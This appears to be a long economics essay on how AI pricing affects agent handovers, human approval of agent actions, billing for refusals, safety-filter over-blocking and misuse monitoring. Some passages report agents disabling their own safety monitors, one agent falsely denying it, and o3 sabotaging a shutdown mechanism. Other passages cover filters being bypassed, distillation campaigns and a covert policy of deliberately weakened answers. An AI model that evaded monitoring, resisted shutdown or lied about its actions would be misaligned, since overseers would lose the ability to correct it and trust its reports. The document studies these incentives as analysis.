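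### The break-even chance of success

An outcome fee creates the sharpest conflict, because the seller can lose its whole fee when the agent hands the job to a person. Salesforce, for instance, usually charges nothing when a person takes over from its Help Agent. Suppose the shop pays $10 for a correct merge and nothing otherwise, and the agent needs another $1 of computing to finish. The seller then expects to profit from continuing whenever the chance of success is above 10 percent.

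That threshold is far too low for the shop. Its staff could finish the job correctly for $15. A wrong merge costs $40, which is $15 for staff to redo the work plus $25 of damage, such as orders sent to the wrong address. The total cost of continuing, counting everyone's costs, is $1 plus $40 times the chance of failure. This is less than $15 only if the chance of success is above 65 percent. When the chance of success is between 10 and 65 percent, the seller gains if the agent continues, although a person should take over.

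A contract can raise the seller's threshold by penalising wrong results or by paying for handovers:

break-even chance = (remaining computing cost + handover fee + penalty) / (success fee + penalty)

| Contract | The seller gains by continuing above |
| --- | --- |
| $10 per success | 10% |
| $10 per success and a $16 penalty for a wrong result | 65% |
| $10 per success and a $25 penalty for a wrong result | 74% |
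| $10 per success and $5.50 for a handover | 65% |

A $25 penalty, equal to the full damage, makes the seller hand over some jobs that the agent should finish, because the seller bears all the damage from a failure but receives only $10 for a success that saves the shop $15. If the success fee were also $15, the $25 penalty would give the right threshold of 65 percent.

A seller deciding whether to continue a job can ignore what it has already spent on computing, because it can't get that money back. If the whole job takes $5 of computing, a seller with the simplest contract needs a 50 percent chance of success to start it, but only a 10 percent chance to continue once it has spent $4. Outcome fees therefore encourage sellers to hand over hopeless jobs at the start and to continue with doubtful ones near the end. In this job, the agent deletes the old records near the end, and that step is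 the hardest to undo.

A vendor that buys tokens from a developer hands tasks to a person sooner. If it pays $2 for tokens that cost the developer $1 to produce, its threshold under the simplest contract is 20 percent. The developer then loses $1 in profit on each handover.

These thresholds hold only if the shop notices every wrong merge. If one in five wrong merges passes as a success and there is no penalty, the seller earns an average of $2 for $1 of computing even on a job the agent is sure to get wrong, so the seller never gains by handing a job over. With a $16 penalty for the errors the shop catches, the threshold is about 57 percent instead of 65.

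A developer that owned part of the shop and charged for computing at cost would choose the right threshold, because it would bear the same fraction of every cost. But this works only if the shop suffers the damage. If the $25 of damage falls on outsiders, such as people whose addresses the agent reveals to strangers, the shop and the developer both gain by having the agent continue whenever the chance of success is above about 7 percent.

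### Paying for handovers

Health systems have long dealt with a similar problem, since a family doctor often acts as a gatekeeper who can treat a patient or refer them to a specialist. *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) models a gatekeeper who is less likely to succeed as problems become more complex, and who knows more than the payer about which problems they can solve. The seller of an agent may similarly know more than the customer about where it fails.

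*Diagnostics and Treatment* (Griebenow and Kifmann, 2021) summarises research on how payment affects these referrals. Doctors who receive a fixed sum per patient have a reason to refer more, since they save the cost of treatment, while doctors who charge for each service have a reason to treat more patients themselves. These incentives match the flat-fee and token columns in the table. The UK once made some family doctors financially responsible for their referrals, which resembles a contract that withholds the fee after a handover. Planned hospital admissions fell, but patients were less satisfied with their care.

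Paying for handovers creates the opposite risk. At $5.50 per handover, a seller could collect money by handing over every job without trying it. A customer could limit this by agreeing on an expected share of jobs to be handed over and paying for handovers only up to that share. Griebenow and Kifmann cite Shumsky and Pinker's finding that bonuses based on referral rates may also need a bonus for the number of patients seen, because a gatekeeper might otherwise reach the target rate while seeing too few patients.

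Malcomson (2004), in *Health Service Gatekeepers*, finds that gatekeepers with incentive contracts have too little reason to investigate costs further when a treatment already looks too expensive. He also finds that gatekeepers who must pay for treatment out of a fixed fee have too much reason to investigate when it looks worthwhile. *Contracts for Healthcare Referral Services* examines penalties for specialists whose treatment fails, since the referring doctor's practice has to pay for the follow-up care. A penalty for wrong results would serve the same purpose in an AI contract.

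The contract must also distinguish an agent that asks for help from one that malfunctions. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, models an insurer that charges a business a toll for each risky action its agent takes. If the agent sends a malformed instruction, nothing happens, so under a poorly written contract this would count as a safe outcome and incur no toll. In one of Chen's tests, Kimi-K2.5 produced malformed instructions about 36 percent of the time, more than any other model.

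Chen proves that a business gains from such failures if the average toll exceeds the value of a working action plus the cost of a failed one. With a $3 toll, an action worth $1.50 and a failure that costs $0.50, each failure leaves the business $1 better off than if the action had worked. The insurer can remove this gain by sending failures to a person and charging at least $1 for each. Because the toll has to exceed the value of the action, the problem arises mainly with very risky actions. Charging the same fee when an agent deliberately asks for help would discourage asking.

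### How people respond when agents ask

Asking a person prevents harm only if the person considers the request carefully. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans, which suggests that they think harder about a few large questions than about many small ones. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. According to The Decoder, an earlier Anthropic study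 found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. More experienced users gave the agent more freedom and did not intervene much more often.

Anthropic then tested whether an automated check could do better. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands, while the automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89 percent. Testers caught about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Using both checks together would have stopped just six more commands than auto mode alone.

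The testers had none of their own files to lose in the test environment, so people may be more careful in real projects. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the product. Its data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. However, users chose which mode to use, and an AI model graded the harm.

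A customer could pay its staff to check more carefully, but the pay required rises as agents improve. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if payment depends only on accuracy, it must grow without limit to keep people checking as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Suppose a careful review takes $1 worth of effort and catches every error. To make the review worthwhile, a bonus for correct results must be at least $10 if the agent is wrong 10 percent of the time, and at least $100 if it is wrong 1 percent of the time. The customer could instead plant known errors, as Anthropic did in its study, and pay staff for finding them.

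Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans in August 2026. Agents can now work longer without interruption, but Claude Code goes back to asking the user if auto mode's check on each action blocks three in a row or twenty in a session. The check uses extra tokens, and Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for them, even though a flat fee gives a developer a reason to leave out checks that cost it money. Anthropic may have expected the check to cost less than it would gain from subscribers who stayed because the agent interrupted them less and did less damage.

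Revenue doesn't easily explain the order of the rollout either. Longer work earns Anthropic more from customers who pay per token, but adds to its costs when subscribers are below their caps. Yet Anthropic changed the default for subscribers first. Auto mode remained optional for API customers because, Anthropic said, it wanted to give administrators time to review the change. It planned to extend the default to API customers and to stop charging them for the check as well. Dropping the charge is a small but direct example of a developer changing the price of a safety measure, though Anthropic's account doesn't show that its form of payment led to the decision.

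### Agents that persist too far

Some agents go ahead when they should stop, even when no fee is at stake. On October 20, 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in both cases the agents considered whether to keep the safeguards but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent then falsely denied it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

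OpenAI said that this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it didn't yet have a "satisfying explanation". It had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. No source ties these cases to pricing. The agents were doing internal work, so no customer's outcome fee depended on it. (The section on liability covers a more serious case, the break-in at Hugging Face.)

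Training that rewards finished tasks may be one reason agents fail to stop. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model, while working on mathematics problems, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It still did so in 7 of 100 runs when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers who ran the experiment attributed the behaviour mainly to training that rewards task completion, rather than to an instinct for self-preservation. Such training resembles an outcome fee, since neither rewards stopping. But a developer can train its models this way however it charges for them, so selling tokens or subscriptions wouldn't remove the problem.

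Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen suggest a closer link between payment and behaviour. They model agents as maximising their seller's profit, either by design or because training passes on the seller's goals. As preliminary evidence, they cite a decline in Claude Code's performance on complex engineering tasks. Boris Cherny of Anthropic attributed the decline to two changes, which let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort to a middle level. Both changes reduced computing use, and the case shows that a seller's settings can make an agent do less work. It doesn't show that the agent itself pursued profit, and doing less work is the opposite of over-persistence.

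### When skipping the check is profitable

A company may also let agents work unchecked because checking costs too much. Catalini and colleagues argue that this is often rational for the company even when it is harmful overall. In their model, a company uses an agent for a task when the agent costs less than a human worker, but has a person check the result only if checking costs less than the company is willing to spend on safety. Tasks that are cheap to automate but expensive to check therefore go unchecked.

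How much a company will spend on checking depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for, as with the extra check in the earlier worked example. Some of the benefits of checking go to other companies, which can use the resulting tools and knowledge, so each company has a further reason to do too little.

Catalini and colleagues express the cost of verification as:

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result is known / expert's experience

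A programmer learns within moments whether code runs, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a strategy worked. Experience lowers the cost of verification unless wages rise faster than experience. If an expert with four times the experience earns eight times as much, verification costs double. The researchers expect fewer people to gain this experience as agents take over junior work.

The danger grows when companies add agents faster than they add people who can check them. Suppose agents complete 1,000 jobs, people can check 600, and 5 percent of the unchecked jobs don't do what the customer intended. That leaves 20 bad jobs undetected. If the number of jobs doubles and people can still check only 600, 70 bad jobs go undetected.

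The argument is theoretical, and Catalini and colleagues don't estimate how many companies face these incentives. It also depends heavily on human checking being reliable. They expect companies to replace human checkers with AI, but warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. Anthropic's study contradicts part of this argument, since its automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments also rejected almost every cheat.

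Neither result settles whether the agent and the automated check share blind spots. Anthropic planted the dangerous commands itself, so its study didn't test whether the check would catch mistakes that Claude makes on its own. In a better test, people would identify agents' real mistakes, with plenty of time and without knowing the automated verdict. Researchers would then compare how well automated checks from the agent's own developer and from another developer catch those mistakes.

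The cost assumption is also weaker for routine actions. Anthropic's check uses few tokens, and some results are easy to verify by other means. Catalini and colleagues themselves give mathematical proofs as an example. Their argument is stronger for work whose faults appear much later, such as a business strategy or a merged database that sends orders to the wrong address months afterwards.

Low liability can't be the only reason people skip checks. Many Claude Code users switch off permission requests even though a mistake could destroy their own work. They may underestimate the risk, or reasonably decide that constant interruptions are worse than rare accidents. Making companies pay for harm to outsiders would give them a stronger reason to check, but it wouldn't make an employee who is tired from reviewing dozens of requests read the next one more carefully.

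The form of payment affects who decides how much to check an agent's work. Customers who pay by token usually decide whether to pay for a review. With an outcome fee, the seller decides how much checking to do before delivery, and it gains nothing from catching errors that only a third party would discover.

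## Refusals: who pays when a model declines

When a model refuses a request, the customer may get nothing, whereas an agent that stops halfway has usually done part of the job. The developer has already used computing power to read the refused request, and someone has to pay for it. The billing rule affects how much a mistaken refusal costs the developer.

A safety filter can block a harmless request, such as a nurse's question about a blood test, or let through a dangerous one, such as a request for help growing a pathogen. A stricter filter blocks more harmless requests as well as more dangerous ones.

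### Who bears each error

| Form of payment | Harmless request refused | Dangerous request answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens, refusals free | Developer loses the sale and the cost of reading the request | Developer earns its usual margin |
| Tokens, refusals billed | Customer pays for a request that got no answer | Developer earns its usual margin |
| Flat subscription | Subscriber gets less for the fee, and the developer saves computing | Developer pays for the computing |
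| Fee per success | Developer loses the fee, and the customer's staff do the work | Developer earns the fee if the requester is satisfied |
| Revenue share or equity stake | Developer shares the customer's lost income | Developer shares the customer's gain, and an owner also shares the loss from a scandal |

Under every form of payment, outsiders suffer most of the damage from a dangerous answer, and the developer pays only its liability share, λ. Payment therefore mainly changes the cost of refusing. A developer that cared only about profit would refuse a request if:

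p × λ × damage > lost profit + (1 − p) × lost goodwill

Here p is the chance that the request is dangerous, and lost goodwill is the future profit the developer loses, on average, by annoying a harmless customer.

Suppose a customer sends Claude Fable 5.2 a request of 100,000 tokens and would get 2,000 back. At list prices this costs 88 cents, and we can assume that half of that is profit. Suppose also that λ is 10 percent and that one mistaken refusal in a thousand drives away a customer worth $5,000 in future profit, so lost goodwill averages $5. If we ignore the cost of reading refused requests, the developer gains by refusing when p is above these levels:

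| Damage from a dangerous answer | Paid by tokens | Paid by flat fee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 | 22% | 18% |
| $1 million | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 22,000 |

The form of payment makes little difference here because the $5 of goodwill is much larger than the 44 cents of profit or computing. If goodwill didn't matter, a developer paid by tokens would refuse requests with more than about a 2 percent chance of a $200 loss, and one on a flat fee would save money by refusing everything. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a developer would lose more from customers leaving than from unsold tokens.

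### Anthropic's billing rules

Anthropic's filters, which it calls classifiers, can block a request before the model writes anything or cut off an answer partway through. With the Claude 4 models, Anthropic already charged for whatever the model had written before a filter stopped it.

Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, with much broader filters. On the same day, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, told customers that Anthropic would not charge for input if it blocked a request before any output. By September, the company had started charging for some of these early refusals. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the charges by category:

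| Category | What the filter looks for | Charge if refused before any output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber | Help with malware or with exploiting software flaws | None |
| Biology | Help with biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Normal price |
| Frontier model development | Help with building competing AI models | Normal price |
| Reasoning extraction | Attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning | Normal price |
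| General harms | Other breaches of the usage policy | None |

If a filter stops an answer midway, Anthropic charges for the input and the output so far, whatever the category. Customers can have a fallback model answer the refused request for a separate charge. The fallback is on by default in Anthropic's own apps, but API customers have to set it up. Without it, they get an empty response that their software may record as a success, because a refusal doesn't produce an error code.

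Anthropic says it charges for early refusals in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It limits the charge to categories where it measures few false positives, and says these categories may change as it keeps measuring. This limit reflects the fact that charging for a refusal is harder to justify when the filter is often wrong.

### A worked bill

The table applies these rules to the request of 100,000 tokens. It uses Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and assumes that the September rules, which name Fable 5 and 5.1, also cover 5.2. Cyber requests fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. Both cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's rate card and *Pricing*. The fallback model starts again and writes 2,000 tokens, and no text is cached.

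| When the filter steps in | Refused as cyber | Refused as biology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any output, no fallback | $0.00 | $0.80 |
| After 2,000 tokens, no fallback | $0.88 | $0.88 |
| Before any output, then Opus answers | $0.55 | $1.35 |
| After 2,000 tokens, then Opus answers | $1.43 | $1.43 |

If Fable had already cached all 100,000 tokens, the early biology refusal would cost 2 cents instead of 80. But each model has its own cache, so Opus would have to store the text again, which normally costs about 63 cents. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund that reduces this to 5 cents, the price of reading the text from a cache. Anthropic applies the refund automatically when its own system handles the fallback. Customers who handle it with their own software must resend the same prompt within five minutes, and they get no refund for requests processed in batches.

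An application vendor that charges by outcome would owe Anthropic 80 cents for the biology request, but it would collect nothing from its customer unless the fallback model succeeded.

### What the charge does to incentives

When early refusals are free, false positives reduce the developer's profit. Suppose again that computing costs half the list price. Anthropic makes 44 cents if Fable answers the request. If a filter wrongly flags it as cyber and Opus answers instead, Anthropic makes at most 28 cents and could lose about 13, depending on how much of the request Fable processed before the block. A more accurate filter would be more profitable.

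The biology charge reverses this. The customer pays $1.35 for an answer from the weaker model, so Anthropic makes at least 67 cents, more than if its filter had worked properly. A long conversation erases the extra profit, because Anthropic sends later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour. If those requests were the same size, Opus's lower price would cancel the gain after two of them. Nothing suggests that Anthropic adjusts its filters to collect this money, and annoyed customers could easily cost it more, but the charge removes a financial reason to fix the filter.

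Harmless users can pay most of the charges for refusals even when a filter has a low false-positive rate. Suppose a million requests include 100 dangerous ones, and a filter catches 99 of those while wrongly flagging one harmless request in a thousand. It flags about 1,000 harmless requests, so harmless users pay for 91 percent of the refusals. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that false-positive rates are lowest in the categories the company charges for, but gives no figures, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers.

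Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a block on a request outside the topics the filter is meant to cover. Those topics include research that could serve good or bad ends ("dual-use" research), such as growing a virus to make a vaccine. A vaccine researcher whose work the filter blocks may therefore pay for the refusal without being counted in the false-positive rate. The filters also check files and search results that Claude reads, so a customer can pay for a refusal triggered by someone else's web page.

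The charge deters attackers more when they need more requests. Ten thousand refused requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $80 at Fable 5.2's input price, which is trivial for the state weapons programmes that Anthropic worries about. Distillation (training a competing model on another model's answers) can involve thousands of fake accounts. Ten million refused requests of the same length would cost $80,000, enough to matter to some distillers. If refusals were free, distillers could look for gaps in the filter without paying for failed attempts, although Anthropic counts every refusal against a customer's rate limit whether or not it charges.

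Charging for refusals is more awkward when the request involves frontier model development. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict customers from using Claude to build competing models, so these refusals protect its business as well as public safety, and a customer can't tell from the bill which purpose a refusal served.

### Over-blocking at launch

At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. It acknowledged that they would catch harmless requests and said it had accepted overly broad filters to release the model sooner. Two months later, it said it had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions.

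Those statements are compatible because an average over all users doesn't show how the refusals were distributed. If one user in twenty worked in biology and hit a filter in every session, and nobody else ever did, the average would be 5 percent. Outside testers found this kind of concentration. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable fell back to Opus on about 8 percent of the tasks in a broad test by the firm Artificial Analysis, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable refused nearly 100 percent of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

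A smaller test by seconds0 used 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic exam set. Fable's filter blocked 43, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The filter blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, 11 of the 15 on virology, and none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Fifteen questions per subject is too few to compare biology and virology closely, but the filter was clearly reacting to a question's subject more than to its danger.

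Even Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

### The hidden limits

Researchers objected most strongly to a safeguard that users couldn't see. When Fable 5 detected work on frontier AI development, such as building systems to train large models, it gave a deliberately weakened answer. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a report on its safety testing, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

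Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called losing access to the best models in this way "appalling". Jeremy Howard of Fast AI argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

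Within about a day of the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The company's explanation, quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), shows that secrecy had a technical advantage. Users can probe a visible safeguard to learn what gets past it, so the developer needs time to make it robust, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new filters.

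The hidden version also created a moral hazard. Anthropic announced no discount, so customers presumably paid full price for answers it had deliberately weakened, and they had no way to find out. A visible refusal may also cost the customer money, but the customer knows to rewrite the request or use another model. The episode involved little revenue, given the 0.03 percent, and Anthropic changed the policy before many customers could have left, so public criticism explains the reversal better than lost sales do.

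### A tighter cyber filter

On June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's filters and used it to find software vulnerabilities. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on July 1.

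Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the method did not give access to anything uniquely dangerous. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99 percent of the time. It acknowledged that this filter would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

By Anthropic's own account, it accepted more false positives to stop something that posed little extra danger. The likely benefit was getting its best model back on sale. Losing all sales of a model for nearly three weeks costs far more than refusing some requests, whether customers pay by the token or by the month. A government that can halt sales therefore gives a developer a reason to over-block that doesn't depend on how the developer is paid.

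### Narrowing the filters

On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology filter that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent across its products. It had rewritten the rules that tell the filter which content to allow, asked inside and outside experts to comment, and retrained the filter on new examples. Users could now ask Fable about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions. The filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research. (The section on misuse monitoring covers programmes that give vetted researchers more access.)

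Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later described the 85 percent figure as a drop in how often harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine triggered the filter, so it doesn't show how the change affected scientists. If most of the original fallbacks came from such questions, total fallbacks could fall by 85 percent while a virologist noticed no improvement.

Anthropic also relaxed the cyber filter when it released Fable 5.1 in September, and told Claude Code users to expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session. Part of the drop came from a policy change rather than better detection. Anthropic now allowed Fable to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write code that exploits them. This partly reversed the tightening in June, which had followed a case of the model finding vulnerabilities.

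Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 as a response to customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that answering customers' concerns could become a pattern for future releases. Customer pressure probably affected the filters, but Anthropic had promised at launch to narrow them as soon as it could, so it might have made similar changes without the complaints.

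Anthropic also had a marketing reason to reduce false positives. It publishes Fable's benchmark scores with the filters on. When a filter intervenes, the task goes to a weaker model or, on some tests, gets a score of zero. Blocking fewer harmless tasks therefore makes Fable look better against rival models.

### What over-blocking cost Anthropic

The launch filters roughly halved Anthropic's revenue from each request that fell back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, which cost half as much per token in June. If 5 percent of sessions had run entirely on Opus and were of average size, Anthropic would have lost about 2.5 percent of its token revenue from Fable. This estimate excludes revenue lost from biologists who saw the restrictions and took their work elsewhere.

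On a flat subscription, the same fallback probably saved Anthropic money, since Opus is likely cheaper to run. In the apps, the conversation stays on Opus after a fallback unless the user switches back. Refusals also cost a developer less when computing capacity is scarce. Anthropic expected such high demand for Fable 5 that it planned to remove the model from subscriptions after two weeks until it had enough capacity.

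The broad filters may have increased Anthropic's revenue overall. The company says that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed Fable's general release by weeks or months. It gave up some usage for safety by not releasing Fable unfiltered, but releasing it sooner brought in revenue from customers whose work the filters didn't affect, while biologists put up with the false positives.

The timing of the billing change is a limited test of whether free refusals encourage accuracy. Anthropic appears to have developed the August biology filter while early refusals were still free, which fits the theory that a developer fixes errors it pays for. It relaxed the cyber filter in September and still doesn't charge for early cyber refusals. But complaints and the original promise to narrow the filters would explain both changes equally well. Anthropic could provide better evidence by publishing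 monthly false-positive rates for each category, with legitimate dual-use work counted separately. If accuracy then stopped improving in the categories it charges for but kept improving in the free ones, the charge would be a plausible cause.

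## Misuse monitoring: the cost of finding and removing harmful customers

After a filter blocks a request, the customer can try again. To stop a persistent abuser, the developer has to recognise a pattern across many requests and close the account. Abusive customers pay like any others, so the developer loses future revenue when it closes an account, in addition to the labour spent finding the abuser.

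Most of the scanning is automatic. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company's classifiers are specialised versions of Claude, each used to detect one kind of violation. Anthropic also compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators then review suspicious activity, try to identify who is behind it, and ban the accounts. If an account shows signs of resale or of operating from a banned country, Anthropic can demand proof of identity. It also refers some cases to the authorities. In the first half of 2026, it sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation, most of them from image matches.

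### How hard a platform screens

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform, such as Facebook, that earns a fee from businesses, some of which harm the platform's users. The mathematics is the same if the victims are bystanders, so the model applies fairly easily to AI.

| In the model | For an AI developer |
| --- | --- |
| Safe and harmful firms | Ordinary and abusive customers |
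| Price per interaction (p) | Fee minus the cost of computing |
| Chance of harm (θ) and its size (d) | How likely a customer is to harm outsiders, and how badly |
| Damages the firm pays | What victims can collect from the abuser |
| Damages the platform pays (w) | What victims can collect from the developer |
| Auditing effort (e) | Share of abusive customers that the developer finds and bans |
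| Cost of auditing, c(e) | Classifiers, investigators and identity checks |

When harmful firms can't be made to pay much for the damage they do, the platform audits only if keeping one loses it money:

p < θ × w

The platform doesn't look for harmful firms at all if it has no liability, and it looks harder as its liability grows.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has 10,000 customers who each bring in $1,000 of profit a year, and 100 of them are abusive. Each abuser has a 10 percent chance of causing $200,000 of harm, or $20,000 on average, and victims can't recover any money from the abuser. If the developer is liable for 5 percent of the harm, it breaks even on each abuser, because its expected damages equal the $1,000 of profit.

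Finding abusers gets harder as fewer remain. Suppose finding a share e of them costs $500,000 × (−ln(1 − e) − e) a year. Finding half of them then costs about $97,000, and finding nine tenths costs about $701,000. The developer does best when e/(1 − e) equals its gain from removing one abuser divided by $5,000.

| Liability share | Gain from removing one abuser | Share of abusers found |
| --- | --- | --- |
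| 0% | −$1,000 | None |
| 5% | $0 | None |
| 10% | $1,000 | 17% |
| 20% | $3,000 | 38% |
| 50% | $9,000 | 64% |
| 80% | $15,000 | 75% |
| 100% | $19,000 | 79% |

Hua and Spier find that full liability can lead to too much screening, because they count the harmful firm's benefit in total welfare. If access is worth $5,000 to an abuser in this example, the best liability share by their standard is 80 percent. But counting the abuser's gain is odd for fraud or espionage, and if we leave it out, full liability leads to the right amount of screening.

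Raising the price above $1,000 would drive out ordinary customers before abusers, because abusers value access more. *Audited Auctions* (2026) describes a similar danger in advertising, where penalties based on inaccurate audits can exclude beneficial advertisers before harmful ones. Abusers would stay away on their own only if victims could collect more than about $40,000 from each one that did harm. Victims are unlikely to collect that much from a foreign intelligence service or a criminal using a false name.

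Hua and Spier show that false positives further weaken the incentive to monitor. At a liability share of 10 percent, the developer in the example gains only about $9,000 a year from monitoring, after costs. If it also banned 10 of its 9,900 ordinary customers by mistake, it would lose $10,000 of profit, so it would want to monitor less or stop.

### How the form of payment changes the incentive

In Hua and Spier's model, it makes no difference whether the firms that remain on the platform pay per interaction or a lump sum. The model assumes that serving a firm costs the platform nothing and that all firms use it equally. Neither assumption holds for AI developers, who pay for computing and have some customers who use thousands of times as much as others.

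Suppose two abusers each do $20,000 of expected harm. One asks a few hundred questions a year on a $20-a-month plan, and the other runs automated requests all day on a $200-a-month plan. Under token billing, each would pay twice the cost of the computing they used.

| | Light abuser | Heavy abuser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing cost per year | $50 | $5,000 |
| Developer's profit, token billing | $50 | $5,000 |
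| Developer's profit, flat fee | $190 | −$2,600 |
| Liability share above which a ban pays, token billing | 0.25% | 25% |
| Liability share above which a ban pays, flat fee | About 1% | 0% |

So a flat fee gives the developer a reason to remove the heavy abuser even if it has no liability, while token billing makes that abuser one of its more valuable customers. A usage cap would shrink the difference. The light abuser brings in so little money that the developer is willing to ban it under either form of payment, and the obstacle is the cost of finding it.

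Most heavy subscribers are harmless, though, and the developer can limit their cost by lowering the usage cap or raising the price, without checking what anyone is doing. A subscriber who asks only ten questions, all about poisons, is very profitable because the answers cost the developer little.

Outcome contracts probably attract fewer abusers, because the developer has to negotiate with each customer and understand its work well enough to define success. A fraud ring would want to avoid that scrutiny. But the developer may still know nothing about the people who use a customer's support agent. Removing a customer is also more expensive. A developer with 20 equally large contracts loses a twentieth of its revenue when it ends one, and it loses more if it owns part of the customer.

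Monitoring is a cost to the developer under every form of payment. Even customers billed by the token, who pay for the extra check in the earlier worked example, normally don't pay for scans of their own accounts.

### Stolen access and resellers

Some abusers don't pay. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes networks of accounts opened with false identities and stolen credit cards. However it charges, a developer has a financial reason to find these accounts, since the cardholder's bank may take the money back. But when someone uses a stolen API key, the bill goes to the key's owner, and the developer gets paid until the owner notices. In one case, hackers suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

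Resellers put another company between the developer and the person using the model. Anthropic doesn't sell to customers in China, so proxy services there buy access through thousands of accounts and pass on other people's requests. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, secretly sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. A developer that looks at one such account sees a mixture of different people's requests and can't tell who sent them.

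Banning fraudulent accounts one at a time achieves little. Anthropic says operators affiliated with Alibaba used nearly 5,000 of them to collect Claude's reasoning for training Alibaba's Qwen models. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second set. Anthropic therefore tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At a hypothetical price of five cents per exchange, ordinary customers would have paid about $7.5 million for them.

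Anthropic had a commercial reason to stop the campaign, because Alibaba's models compete with Claude. That reason doesn't exist when the victims are strangers, so the campaign doesn't prove that a developer will give up a lot of token revenue to stop misuse. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to cut off Chinese companies in general, a decision that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said cost several hundred million dollars.

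Abusers can also move to a competitor. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. If half the abusers banned in the numerical example did the same harm with a rival's model, each ban would prevent $10,000 of harm on average instead of $20,000. The developer's own liability would still fall by the full amount. Sharing findings with other developers, as Anthropic says it does where appropriate, makes a ban more useful to outsiders but doesn't increase the developer's revenue.

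Legitimate sales through cloud platforms can also reduce what a developer sees. Anthropic says it does image matching on its own products, but doesn't mention cloud platforms. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that when a customer uses Fable through Amazon Bedrock or Google's agent platform, the stored conversations stay with Amazon or Google. The cloud company also handles the customer's account, so it may be better able than the developer to notice that several suspicious accounts belong to one buyer.

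### Customers who want no records

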